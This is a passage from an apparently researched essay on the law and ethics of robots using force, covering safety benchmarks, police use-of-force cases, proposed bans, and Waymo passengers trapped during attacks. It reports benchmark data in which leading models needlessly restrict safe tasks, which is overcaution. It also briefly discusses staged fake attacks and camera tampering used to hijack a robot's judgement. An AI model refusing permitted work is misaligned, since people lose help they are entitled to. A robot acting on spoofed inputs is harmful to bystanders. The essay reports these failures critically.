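Models have improved since, and newer tests cover in more detail what a robot should do about a danger. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images. The model had to choose a response, such as carrying on, refusing, asking a question, adding precautions or calling a human. To count as fully correct, it usually also had to identify the hazard and propose a workable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting 56.1% of the single-image tasks and 61.5% of the sequence tasks fully correct.

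For reasonable belief, the two directions of error are more informative than the total. This table shows how often a model carried on when the situation called for caution, and how often it restricted a task that was safe:

| Model | Missed dangers, single images | Needless restrictions, single images | Missed dangers, sequences | Needless restrictions, sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.6% | 49.2% | 3.4% | 42.1% |
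| GPT-6 Astra | 6.5% | 41.7% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 64.7% | 1.9% | 23.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B after safety training | 7.0% | 17.4% | 0.0% | 71.9% |

The leading models rarely miss a danger but often see one where there is none. Safety training pushed the small model in the same direction. These figures are not false-alarm rates for a guard robot, because a "restriction" may be just a question or an extra precaution, and the tasks contain far more hazards than an ordinary day in a shop. Even so, the lowest rate of needless restriction among the leading models is more than 2,000 times the 0.01% false-alarm rate at which half of the shop robot's alarms would be real. Such caution is sensible in a robot that responds to danger by stopping, but it would be dangerous in one that responds by shoving somebody.

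Cui and colleagues also tested whether models use the order of events, which was the central question in Williams's case. When they shuffled the earlier images in each sequence, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of fully correct answers fell by 13 percentage points, so it was relying on the order. The other four models' results hardly changed, so a robot built on one of them would have trouble telling who attacked first.

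Results on physical robots are less encouraging. *LEASH* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon never succeeded safely when a physical robot had to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife. The two GPT models rarely declined such tasks in simulation, but many trials on the physical robot never reached the required movement. Safe performance in simulation is therefore weak evidence of how a robot will behave next to people.

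*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) showed three models that turn images directly into movement videos in which a hazard led to visible harm. The models' most common first response was to move towards the danger. A guard might have a reason to do that, but nothing suggests that their movement was an attempt to help. A robot that did this during a fight would look to a bystander as if it were joining in.

Reaction speed is also poorly tested. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that models detected household hazards best at five video frames per second, because slower sampling missed brief events and faster sampling added noise. At that rate, the fast robot in the timing example would see seven or eight frames before having to commit. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), existing benchmarks measure reactions in simulation and predicted intervention times in videos, but not a real robot's full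 delay from event to movement.

Developers are meanwhile making robots better at stopping for people. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says that Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model for robots is better at noticing people nearby and stopping the robot safely if someone comes too close. In Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, a humanoid halts when a person is near and resumes work once the area is clear. A false alarm in this setting delays work by a few seconds, so a low threshold for stopping makes sense. But a robot that halts whenever someone comes close cannot step between two people, and a maker who wanted it to would have to switch off or override one of its most useful safety features.

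Simple rules of this kind do not need a language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) points out that ordinary monitoring software can easily enforce a limit such as stopping when a person is within half a metre. It also argues that a language model that cannot reliably keep to a numerical limit should not be trusted with vaguer safety judgements. Deciding whether one person is attacking another is among the vaguest of these.

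Parada describes a new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that tests, among other things, whether a model requests human intervention when it is uncertain. Such intervention would suit version B, where staff can check whether the phone in a customer's pocket is the customer's own, but it would rarely be fast enough for the knife attack in version C.

### Faked attacks and hijacked robots

All these error rates apply only if nobody is trying to fool the robot. Two teenagers could stage a fight with a rubber knife to see what the robot does, or someone could provoke it into hitting a third person. Pranks fool human guards too, and the law forgives a reasonable mistake. But a gesture that sets off one robot will probably set off every robot with the same software, while a trick that works on one guard may fail on the next. Once a video of the trick spreads, the false-alarm rate measured before the robot's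 release no longer applies.

Hijacking is worse because the robot's own judgement no longer plays any part. *Policing Police Robots* warns that armed robots with some autonomy are likely to be vulnerable to hacking as well as malfunction, given the flaws researchers have found in connected cars and insulin monitors. A hijacked robot is the hacker's weapon, and the people around it may defend themselves as they would against any other. Subtler interference might change only what the cameras seem to show, so that the robot uses force to defend a customer from someone who is standing still.

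*Policing Police Robots* notes that a human supervisor's approval may mean little as a safeguard if the supervisor cannot tell how the robot reached its conclusion. The supervisor should therefore see the camera footage as well as the robot's conclusion. Footage may not help if someone has tampered with the cameras, so a robot that can use force should also have an independent sensor or a witness to check against.

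### A high threshold on the battlefield

The most direct case for a demanding standard of certainty comes from military medicine. The laws of war protect medics from attack but let them carry small arms, because soldiers sometimes attack them anyway. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield*, concludes that robots that carry the wounded to safety should, in principle, be armed as well. The robot has no life to protect, but if it is disabled, it cannot fetch the next casualty. Defending a patient on board is easier to justify, since a human life is directly at stake.

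Retter says the software should not use any force without a high degree of certainty that an attack is unlawful. The laws of war are full of exceptions that are hard to program. For example, medics may not use force to prevent the enemy from capturing them or checking that they are really doing medical work. A robot that misheard a shouted instruction in the noise of battle might shoot a soldier who only wanted to inspect it.

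A robot can meet a higher standard than a human medic because waiting is less dangerous for it. A medic who waits to be sure may be killed, but a sturdy robot can let the other side fire first and shield the patient with its body. It can also speak and use non-lethal options before shooting. In the formula, durability lowers *B*, the good that immediate force adds, and so raises the threshold.

Retter gives no figure for the required certainty. The argument is stronger for threats to the robot than for threats to the patient, because a robot can absorb a first shot aimed at the patient only if it is standing in the way. In the shop, waiting for the first blow would be right in version A but could be fatal to the customer in version C. Attacks are also far more common on battlefields, so an alarm there is more likely to be real than the same alarm in a shop.

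Retter's most transferable condition is that a robot should not carry weapons unless its accuracy can be assured. Otherwise, Retter argues, armies should keep using humans or robots that cannot fight. Retter would accept some mistakes from a robot if it made fewer than humans do. By that standard, nobody has yet shown that a shop robot should be allowed to hit people, because nobody has published a comparison of how well robots and human guards recognise real assaults.

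### When a frightened person may damage a robot

People can also misjudge robots, and the law gives them wide latitude when they do. Froomkin and Colangelo summarised their work on self-defence against robots in *Self-defense against overflying drones*, a 2014 guest post on The Volokh Conspiracy. They argue that someone who reasonably fears harm from a robot may respond in proportion to that harm, just as with any other threat. Because a robot is property, force that would be excessive against a human attacker will often be reasonable against a machine.

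A person who fears that a robot will injure her or somebody else has the most freedom to use force against it. If the robot threatens only her property, she may not do more damage than the property is worth, with some allowance for a hasty guess. As Froomkin puts it in GE's *Robot law preventing serious and subtle threats*, the fancier a drone looks, the less right you have to damage it. Froomkin and Colangelo dislike this result because it rewards designers for making robots look expensive. The risk to other people also matters, so shooting down a drone in a city will rarely be reasonable.

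Most people can't tell what an unfamiliar robot can do by looking at it, so the law will tend to treat an overcautious use of force against it as reasonable. Froomkin and Colangelo therefore propose banning armed robots and requiring warning lights, registration numbers and markings that show a robot's capabilities. They would treat falsely declaring a robot harmless as fraud or worse, and punish misidentifying a robot about as severely as falsifying a number plate.

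This means that Unitree's bodyguard video, which shows an H2-X fighting off a man with a stick, unintentionally gives viewers better legal grounds to fear the next humanoid that approaches them. The clip from Saratov does the same for small shop robots. A shop that wants to keep its robot intact might do better to buy one that cannot fight and to label it clearly as such.

*Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* uses three imagined encounters to show how easily a robot can frighten someone. In the first, a robot follows a tired person home at night, keeping a polite distance, and then speeds up to overtake. In the second, a robot at a bus stop positions itself in a waiting passenger's view so that its movements are easy to follow, but it blocks the view of the buses and seems fixated on the passenger. In the third, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down,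 which is its safe mode but makes no sense to the person it startled.

The paper considers force justified in all three cases, and argues that people should need less reason to defend themselves against a robot than against a human, because they have no settled expectations of robots. This is persuasive for the walk home, where a frightened person might well hit out as the robot accelerates, but much less so for the robot that has sat down. The collision is over by then, and kicking it looks more like retaliation than defence, however confusing the robot's behaviour was.

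### Force that the robot may not resist

The law allows defence only against unlawful force, so a robot may not resist a person whose force against it is lawful. The robot acts on the shop's authority, and the shop has no right to stop a customer from pushing away a machine that he reasonably fears. Some theorists would say that the mistaken customer is excused rather than justified, but this changes little in practice because the robot can usually protect itself by backing off.

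Another problem with Version A is that the robot often cannot tell why the customer shoved it. He might be a vandal, or he might have panicked when it turned towards him. If he is a vandal, pushing back saves the shop a small repair bill, but if he panicked, it injures somebody who was entitled to shove. Under the formula, the robot would therefore have to be very close to 100% sure that he is a vandal before using force. Pushing back would also make the robot look more dangerous and give the customer a better reason to hit it again.

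The robot needs a way to show that it is no threat. People can do this by stepping back. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* gives the example of *Rowe v. United States*, in which Rowe kicked a man and then stepped back, and the man came at him with a knife. The court held that stepping back had revived Rowe's right to defend himself, because people understand it as leaving the fight. Robots have no equally familiar signal, but manufacturers could agree on one, such as stopping, lowering the arms and saying "I have stopped". A customer who kept hitting the robot after that would find it hard to claim that he was still afraid, and the shop could seek compensation from him for the damage.

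Version C can produce a conflict in which everyone has acted reasonably. Suppose the robot has correctly identified a man with a knife and is holding his arm when another customer sees a machine gripping a man and swings a stool at it. Her belief that the robot is attacking him is mistaken but reasonable, so the robot may not strike her. It should put up with the blows, say loudly that the man has a knife, and keep hold of him for as long as the knife is a danger, because letting go would leave him free to stab his victim.

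## Police use-of-force rules as a model

If a police officer were holding the man with the knife, the customer with the stool would probably recognise the uniform and leave the officer alone. If she hit the officer anyway, he could arrest her. Police rules are a natural model for guard robots because police officers also use force largely on other people's behalf, and an organisation chooses their weapons, training and instructions in advance. But judges wrote those rules for officers who can be killed, and some of the latitude they give exists only because of that risk.

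Police may also use force for more purposes than private self-defence allows. A private person may generally use force only to avert a harm, apart from narrow exceptions such as the shopkeeper's power to detain a shoplifter. An officer may also use force to arrest someone or prevent an escape, even when nobody is in danger. Officers usually need not retreat either, because they could make few arrests if they backed away from everyone who resisted. Officers have both powers because of their office. A shop's robot has neither, and lawmakers would have to decide whether a police robot should.

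### Garner, Graham and Barnes

American courts judge police force under the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which bans unreasonable seizures. Shooting a suspect counts as seizing him.

In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the Supreme Court held that police may use deadly force to stop a fleeing suspect only if they have probable cause to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to the officer or others. They must also warn him first where feasible. The case arose from a burglary in Memphis, where an officer shot fifteen-year-old Edward Garner in the back of the head as he climbed a fence behind the house. The officer was reasonably sure that Garner was unarmed, but Tennessee law allowed the shooting.

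The *Garner* rule would apply almost unchanged if the officer were a machine. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari divide police rules into those that constrain officers and those that empower them. They argue that constraints generally carry over to robots, because an arbitrary search does the same harm whether an officer or a robot carries it out. *Garner* is such a constraint, and if anything, shooting is harder to justify for a machine, because a drone can often follow a fleeing suspect until someone catches him.

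Most of the latitude comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue and hurried out again. Nothing had happened in the shop, but a police officer found his behavior suspicious and stopped the car. The opinion, which FindLaw reprints, describes how other officers handcuffed Graham, ignored his friend's explanation, shoved his face against the car and threw him headfirst into a police vehicle. He suffered a broken foot and an injured shoulder.

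The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower court to reconsider under a new test. Force is lawful if it was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, whatever the officer's motives. Police Magazine quotes the three factors that courts weigh: how serious the suspected crime is, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether he is resisting arrest or trying to flee. Judges must also allow for "split-second judgments" in tense and uncertain situations. Constitutional Law Reporter (2020) quotes the Court's statement that "not every push or shove" breaks the law, even if it later seems unnecessary. The allowance for split-second judgments covers police force in general, although the officers didn't have to make one about Graham, who was already in handcuffs when they threw him into the car.

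Parts of this test suit a machine rather well. Courts disregard the officer's motives, and a robot has none. They also disregard hindsight. FLETC's *Part II*, a guide from the federal police training centres, explains that if Connor had learned the next day that Graham had a violent record, this could not have helped him. A robot's logs would record what it had registered at the time, so the hindsight rule would be easier to apply to a robot than to a human. However, the rule should protect only the decision on the scene, not the choices of the engineers who wrote the software, because they had months to think and were not making snap judgements.

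The three factors apply less evenly to robots. A robot can assess the seriousness of a crime only if it knows what the crime was. Resistance to arrest matters only if the robot has the power to arrest. When no officer is present, only threats to others count.

The U.S. Supreme Court's latest major decision on police use of force, *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), concerns how far back judges should look. In April 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later, unable to see inside, he fired twice into the car and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix, because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach. Judges must consider all the circumstances, with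 no time limit, because earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look either more threatening or more innocent.

*Barnes* may be the most useful American case for robots. A machine's conduct in the last two seconds of an encounter is the easiest to defend, because its software may have no good options left by then. If a police robot walks into the path of a moving car, registers the car as a threat and fires at the driver, a court applying *Barnes* can consider why the robot walked into the road.

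The justices left open whether an officer should lose his case because he created the danger himself. Felix's side argued that an officer who makes a mistake keeps his right to defend himself. That is a serious argument for a human being, whose life is at stake even when the danger is his own fault, but it doesn't apply to a robot, which has no right to defend itself.

### Stricter rules abroad

The United Nations' Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials (1990) are stricter than *Graham*. Officers should try non-violent means first. They may use firearms against people only to counter grave dangers, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Under *Graham*, an officer need not choose the mildest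 option that would work, as long as the one he chose was reasonable. The Principles are not a treaty, but courts cite them.

A machine could be held to every part of the UN standard, because none of it depends on the officer's fear. The Principles also urge governments to give officers shields, helmets and bulletproof vehicles so that they need weapons less often. A robot can serve the same purpose, without using force on anyone, by carrying a camera into a dangerous room or taking a bullet that would have hit an officer.

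The European Court of Human Rights took the strict approach further in *McCann and Others v. United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army whom they believed to be about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None was carrying a weapon or a detonator, and the car contained no bomb. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, lethal force must be "absolutely necessary". The judges accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed, for good reasons, what their superiors had told them, and did not fault them for shooting. But they held, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, because the authorities could have stopped the suspects at the border and had made too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong.

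*McCann* fits machines better than any of the American cases do, because earlier planning largely determines how a machine behaves in an emergency. A manufacturer whose update classes a hand in a pocket as a weapon is in much the same position as the people who briefed the soldiers. If the robot then shoots someone, a court following *McCann* would examine the update and the decision to send the robot out. The nine dissenting judges warned against judging the operation with hindsight. Their warning is fair for a plan that people made once, under pressure, on incomplete intelligence, but it is weaker for software, because testers can run the same situation a thousand times before anyone is in danger.

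### What is left of the latitude

*Graham* gives officers latitude mainly because they often have to decide in an instant and may die if they decide wrongly. Neither reason seems at first to apply to a robot.

Joh makes a cautious version of this argument in *Policing Police Robots*. Courts defer to officers because human judgement is fallible under stress, but a machine feels neither fear nor anger, so perhaps the law should recognise fewer situations in which a robot may reasonably use force. Isaacs and colleagues more firmly warn lawmakers against the "human analogue trap" of treating robots like officers without considering why the rule for officers exists. For example, police may pat down a suspect for weapons to protect themselves, but an operator who is nowhere near the suspect has little need of that power. Similarly, force that may be justified when someone shoots at officers is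 hardly justified when someone shoots at a robot.

A bullet aimed at a robot can still hit the person behind it. A robot may also be there to protect someone, and *Graham* covers threats to "others" as well as to officers. Isaacs and colleagues show how to adjust a police rule for robots. After an arrest in a house, police may search the other rooms for people who might attack them. The search can also protect anyone else at home, so the paper suggests that a robot might make it only if officers have reason to believe that other people are present. Lawmakers can adjust a rule on force in the same way, by disregarding the danger to the machine and checking whether the danger to people is enough to justify the force the rule permits.

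An attacker moves just as fast when the officer is a machine, so the argument about haste is only partly right. A remote operator may be calmer than an officer at the scene, but also sees less. Courts should therefore make some allowance for a robot that had only seconds to protect a person, but none for one that was protecting only itself and could have waited.

Joh considers a harder case, in which a police robot, with a human's authorisation, uses proportionate, non-lethal force to save itself from destruction. The force might be justified if somebody's life depended on the robot, as with the robots that carry wounded soldiers, but the robot's own survival would not help justify it.

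### Dallas, 2016

American police first killed someone with a robot in July 2016. The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots* recounts that a sniper, Micah Johnson, shot at officers during a protest march in Dallas, killing five and wounding seven others and two civilians. He took cover in a parking garage. After negotiations broke down, officers attached a pound of plastic explosive to a Remotec F-5, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, drove it to him and detonated the explosive. The police chief said he had seen no other option. A grand jury later found the decision justified, according to Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots*.

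The *Garner* standard is fairly easy to satisfy here, because Johnson had just killed five people and would probably have shot at anyone who came near. The officers used the robot as a weapon, and it made no decisions itself.

The UN standard is harder to meet. Johnson was cornered, and the robot let police kill him without anyone walking into his line of fire. The robot also made it safer to wait or to try gas. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether waiting was realistic, because that depends on what else he could have done from where he was. The allowance for split-second judgement should have counted for little, since the officers had time to build a bomb.

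Not all civil-liberties groups condemned the decision at the time. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, Stanley (2016) wrote for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that killing by remote-controlled robot might be appropriate in extraordinary situations where lethal force is justified. He worried mainly that police would overuse armed robots as they became cheaper and more common.

### San Francisco's reversal

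Six years later, San Francisco had to decide whether its police could use robots to kill, as Dallas police had done. A new state law required local approval for military-style police equipment, so the department had to submit a policy. The Independent's *Police want to give robots the power to kill people* reported that local lawmakers first proposed that "robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person". A later draft instead allowed police to kill with robots if there was an imminent risk to the lives of officers or the public that outweighed any other force option. The Western Journal's *Police Robots Authorized to Kill* reported that the police said they had no specific plan to use the power and would need it only in rare and exceptional circumstances.

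The city's Board of Supervisors approved the draft by eight votes to three in late November 2022. A week later, after a public outcry, it reversed itself and banned deadly force by robots. Oakland's police had dropped a similar idea that October, a day after a news report about robots armed with shotguns.

The draft was stricter than *Graham* in requiring an imminent threat to life. But it gave risk to officers the same weight as risk to the public, even though police send robots mainly to keep officers out of danger. Its wording was also unclear, because a risk cannot "outweigh" an option. The drafters presumably meant that no other option would work, and they should have written that. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposed the draft, warned of mission creep, in which police acquire equipment for extreme cases and end up using it casually. It cited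 military-grade drones over protests and a police drone outside an activist's window.

### The rules in 2026

Police in the United States still face few specific limits on robots that use force. In 2023, Isaacs and colleagues noted that federal aviation rules prohibited arming drones and that seven states had addressed armed drones in their own laws, but they found very little regulation of ground robots. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, writes that no laws protect residents from enforcement by armed drones and robots, which is close to the truth for ground robots but too sweeping for drones. The general rules on police force still apply to whoever is operating the machine.

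State legislators have tried to regulate armed robots, mostly without success. The furthest-reaching attempt, California's AB 2681, passed both chambers in 2024 without a "no" vote, according to ACLU California Action (2024). It would have banned making, selling or operating a robot fitted with a weapon, with fines of $100 to $2,000 (CalMatters, *AB 2681*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) defends using remotely operated robots to drive armed suspects out of barricaded rooms with less-lethal force.

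A Massachusetts bill to ban armed robots failed despite support from the state's ACLU chapter and Boston Dynamics, the best-known maker of robot dogs. It would also have stopped police from using robots to threaten or physically restrain people, according to Gizmodo's *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots*. In New York, legislators proposed banning armed police robots as well as unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury", a definition that could cover almost any robot heavy enough to be useful. A separate New York bill dealt with civilians who arm robots, while a Montana proposal would have applied to police as well, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

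Some politicians and companies, by contrast, now want drones to use force. The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, which Senator Jim Justice's office promotes, would streamline the process for police tactical teams to get permission to fly drones armed with Tasers or other non-lethal weapons. The company Campus Guardian Angel planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, with drones that crash into an attacker or spray him with irritant. EFF objects that the demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that a gunman firing at a small drone could hit people fleeing behind it.

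In 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose machines. Adam Bry, the head of the drone maker Skydio, has since called it "misguided" for a company to decide from an office which uses of its drones to ban. He was answering a question about the military, but Skydio also supplies many police departments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation concludes that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on law. The pledges are a weak safeguard because a company can abandon its pledge without anyone's permission.

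### Who should decide, and how much force

The main proposals reject letting software decide to use force on a person. Joh would ban police robots that make this decision alone until there are policies on control, security and accountability. She wants national rules, and suggests that the federal government could set them as conditions on the money it gives local police for robots. Isaacs and colleagues call autonomous weapons in policing a "non-starter". EFF would ban them too.

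Joh disagrees with Isaacs and colleagues about robots that a human controls. Joh doubts that a ban on lethal police robots would last. Even Tasers sometimes kill (at least 48 people died in incidents involving police Tasers in 2015), so allowing robots to use a little force means, in practice, allowing some deaths. She also expects police to demand armed robots once criminals have them. Isaacs and colleagues answer that this demand would make sense only if an armed police robot could disable a criminal's armed robot.

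They think there is a strong case for never arming police robots at all. But they expect some places to arm them anyway, so they propose conditions much stricter than those for human officers. Lawmakers might allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor approved its use, and independent reviewers would publish a report after every use. These conditions would probably have ruled out the Dallas bomb, because it replaced one kind of lethal force with another.

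The Policing Project at New York University, where Isaacs works, has since taken a firmer line and wants a moratorium on all robotic force, lethal or not, until there is better evidence. It would let robots touch people only in limited circumstances, such as protecting someone during a search and rescue. The project's *Accountability*, part of its framework for regulators, adds that human operators should decide how a robot interacts with people and that the system should log their commands automatically. Manufacturers would have to be able to disable a robot if a department misused it.

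The ACLU went furthest in 2022, proposing a ban on all force by police robots, including pushing, nudging and pressing, while still allowing robots for work such as bomb disposal. Under *Graham*, courts excuse some unnecessary shoves by human officers, but the proposal would bar a robot from deliberately nudging anyone. Courts make this allowance because arrests are frightening and chaotic for the officer, a reason that does not apply to someone operating a robot from a van.

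### The case for a flat ban, and its limits

Supporters of a ban argue that force becomes too easy to use when the person using it faces no risk. The ACLU considers overuse inevitable and expects operators to hit unintended targets. Isaacs and colleagues add that a suspect may seem less human on a screen than in person, and that responsibility may become unclear when several people watch the same feed. They also acknowledge that a group watching from safety may stay calmer, and that the question needs more study. The United States has had too few cases of robotic force for anyone to show yet which effect is stronger.

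Under the doctrine of qualified immunity, American police officers who use too much force do not have to pay damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, and courts often require an earlier case with nearly identical facts. One man sued after officers released a police dog on him while he was sitting with his arms raised. An earlier ruling had forbidden releasing a dog on someone who was lying down, but the court held that this was not close enough. Almost every injury by a robot will involve new facts, so victims could lose repeatedly. A clear statutory ban, with its own right to sue, would let them seek damages without finding a matching earlier case.

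A ban is also easier to enforce than a list of conditions, and it is easier to pass before police departments have bought expensive armed machines they would have to give up.

Opponents of a ban can point to cases in which a robot probably made an encounter safer. In 2016 Los Angeles County deputies used a robot with a claw to take a gun away from an armed, barricaded man. An officer reaching for the same gun might well have shot him. Robots also give police more choice of weapon, since an officer has to stand dangerously close to an armed man to use a Taser, and a robot can take the officer's place. Isaacs and colleagues fear that if a ban kept police from using a robot that could have stopped a massacre, there would be a rush to deregulate that would leave things worse than careful rules would have.

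The Los Angeles case is a weaker objection than it looks, because a robot can take a gun from beside somebody without touching him, and a ban on force against people could allow that. A 2024 case in Lubbock, Texas, is a better test. According to Governing, police used a robot to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself, and when he fled, the operators drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. A ban on firearms alone would not have applied, because the robot carried no gun. Yet a heavy machine resting on a man's chest can stop him breathing, and an operator cannot feel him struggle, so the ACLU is right that rules about weapons are not enough. San Francisco's ban covers only deadly force, so police could still argue that pinning is milder and therefore allowed.

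Its ban on nudging still goes slightly too far if it has no exception for rescue. A robot that pushes an unconscious man out of the path of a fire uses force on him only in the most literal sense. The Policing Project's rule is better here because it allows contact that protects the person touched and puts a moratorium on the rest until there is evidence that robotic force does more good than harm. A moratorium may also be easier to defend after a disaster than a permanent ban, because its supporters have already said what evidence would change their minds.

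A shop robot should have no more freedom than a police robot, because its owner has no power of arrest to give it. In version B of the shop example, the thief's flight therefore does not expand what the shop may do to protect its stock. In version D, the owner wants the same control that the Policing Project would require of every police department and manufacturer, so a robot that resisted her would fail a basic condition for police use. The model is most restrictive in version C. Under the Policing Project's rule, the robot might pull the customer out of the attacker's reach, but it could not shove or hold the attacker. Even pulling the customer away would require a human operator's decision, which would probably come too late in a knife attack.

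## Retreat and de-escalation: the rules and the evidence that training works

Because police have to make arrests, they have no duty to retreat, but that reason does not apply to a shop robot. Private citizens have other reasons for standing their ground, and legal systems differ in how much weight they give those reasons.

### When a defender must walk away

A *duty to retreat* bars a defender from using deadly force if he could escape the danger in complete safety. A *stand-your-ground* rule removes that duty for anyone who is lawfully present. Thirty-eight American states have such a rule, while eleven, including New York and Massachusetts, impose a duty to retreat. In Wisconsin, a defender need not retreat, but a jury may consider whether he could have done so when it decides whether he reasonably thought force was necessary. English law is much the same.

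Even the eleven states that require people to retreat let them stay put in their own homes. Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii and Nebraska extend this to the workplace, so a shop assistant there need not flee the shop.

The duty to retreat applies only to deadly force, so nobody has to look for an exit before pushing a drunk away. Retreat must also be completely safe, so a person doesn't have to run across a motorway to escape. Under section 3.05 of the Model Penal Code, someone protecting another person has to retreat only if he knows that doing so will make that person completely safe.

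A robot guarding goods may not use deadly force, so the ordinary duty to retreat before using deadly force would rarely affect it. It is more useful to ask whether machines should have a wider duty to retreat before using *any* force.

### Dignity and giving way

One traditional argument for standing one's ground is that running away is humiliating. The Supreme Court of Ohio held in 1876 that a "true man" who was not at fault did not have to flee from a murderous attacker. The other argument is that innocent people should not have to yield to wrongdoers. Poland's Supreme Court took this view in 1972, holding that a victim did not have to run away or hide in a locked room. Supporters of a duty to retreat answer that even an attacker's life is worth more than somebody's pride, which is a good answer as long as leaving is safe.

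Dignity gives a shop robot no reason to stand its ground. Stepping back could at most embarrass its owner, and that doesn't justify having the robot shove a customer.

It is harder to dismiss the argument that if robots always yield, people will learn that they can mistreat them, because the vandal is wronging the owner, who is a person. This has already happened to Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) describes a man who stops in front of the company's cars, traps them with orange cones, and throws eggs at them. Waymo counted at least 30 such attacks and spent about $2,000 on cleaning. Denver's prosecutors declined to bring charges and called it a civil matter.

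Still, a car that forced its way past the cones might break the man's leg and save only the cost of cleaning. The owner can defend her rights later in court, and the car's cameras give her unusually good evidence. The San Francisco District Attorney charged a man over a series of attacks on Waymos in 2025. He had allegedly dived onto the bonnet of one, put a cone over its sensors, and damaged the tyres and mirror of another. This remedy depends on prosecutors who are willing to use it, as Denver shows. Their reluctance is a reason to press them or to sue, but it does not make force against an egg-thrower proportionate.

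So a machine that is protecting only itself or goods should have the wider duty to retreat before using any force, provided that its leaving makes nobody worse off.

### The taxi that could not leave

That proviso matters most when the machine has a passenger inside. In January 2026, Doug Fulop and two others were riding in a Waymo in San Francisco when a man attacked it. He tried to open the locked doors and said he wanted to kill them, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026). They called the police and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. The software also prevents a rider from taking over from the driver's seat.

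After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him. He wandered far enough from the car that it drove away. A police report supports Fulop's account.

Sherman Watson had a worse experience on 9 May. Two men stopped his Waymo at a junction in the same city, and the car stayed put after one grabbed the bumper. Remote staff declined to move it while the men smashed its windows and climbed on it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599*. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that the attack lasted about ten minutes. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered, and he could not sound the horn. He reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared for his life. Waymo later refused to give him the footage.

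Other people have exploited the same weakness with less violence. KQED reported on two men who stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a man with a knife who approached another Waymo at a traffic light, then shrugged and walked off. ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* reports that a man tried to cover the car's sensors, which a Berkeley engineer compares to blindfolding a driver. One of the passengers said they could have run away if they had been on foot.

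Engineers treat stopping as the safe response because it protects people outside the car. But stopping is not a retreat for a passenger under attack, because it leaves them beside the attacker. The passenger is then much like a victim hiding in a locked room, which the Polish judges said a victim need not do.

### What the operators allow

Waymo advises threatened riders to call 911 and warns that the car may stay put until the police arrive. Waymo may also speak to bystanders through an external speaker. Nobody at the company can simply drive the car away. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff answer questions from the car's software and offer advice, which it may reject. About 70 of these staff are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

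The one exception is that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, although The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they have done so only in training.

Other operators have similar limits. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US senator Ed Markey that Aurora's staff cannot remotely drive its trucks, and May Mobility told Markey the same about its own vehicles. A good safety argument for this design is that hackers will find it harder to steer a vehicle from a distance if employees cannot do so.

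A person on the scene can take over a driverless car, but not quickly. During a shooting in 2026, a police officer who had to move a stopped Waymo took about 30 seconds to get into the driver's seat. He then took nearly a minute more, while in contact with the company, to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That would have been fast enough to help Fulop or Watson, if an officer had been there.

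### When the car should move

The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* raises the question of whether a robotaxi may endanger attackers to protect its passengers, and whether the legal standards for human self-defence can apply. Those standards can apply up to a point, if we first consider what a human driver could have done.

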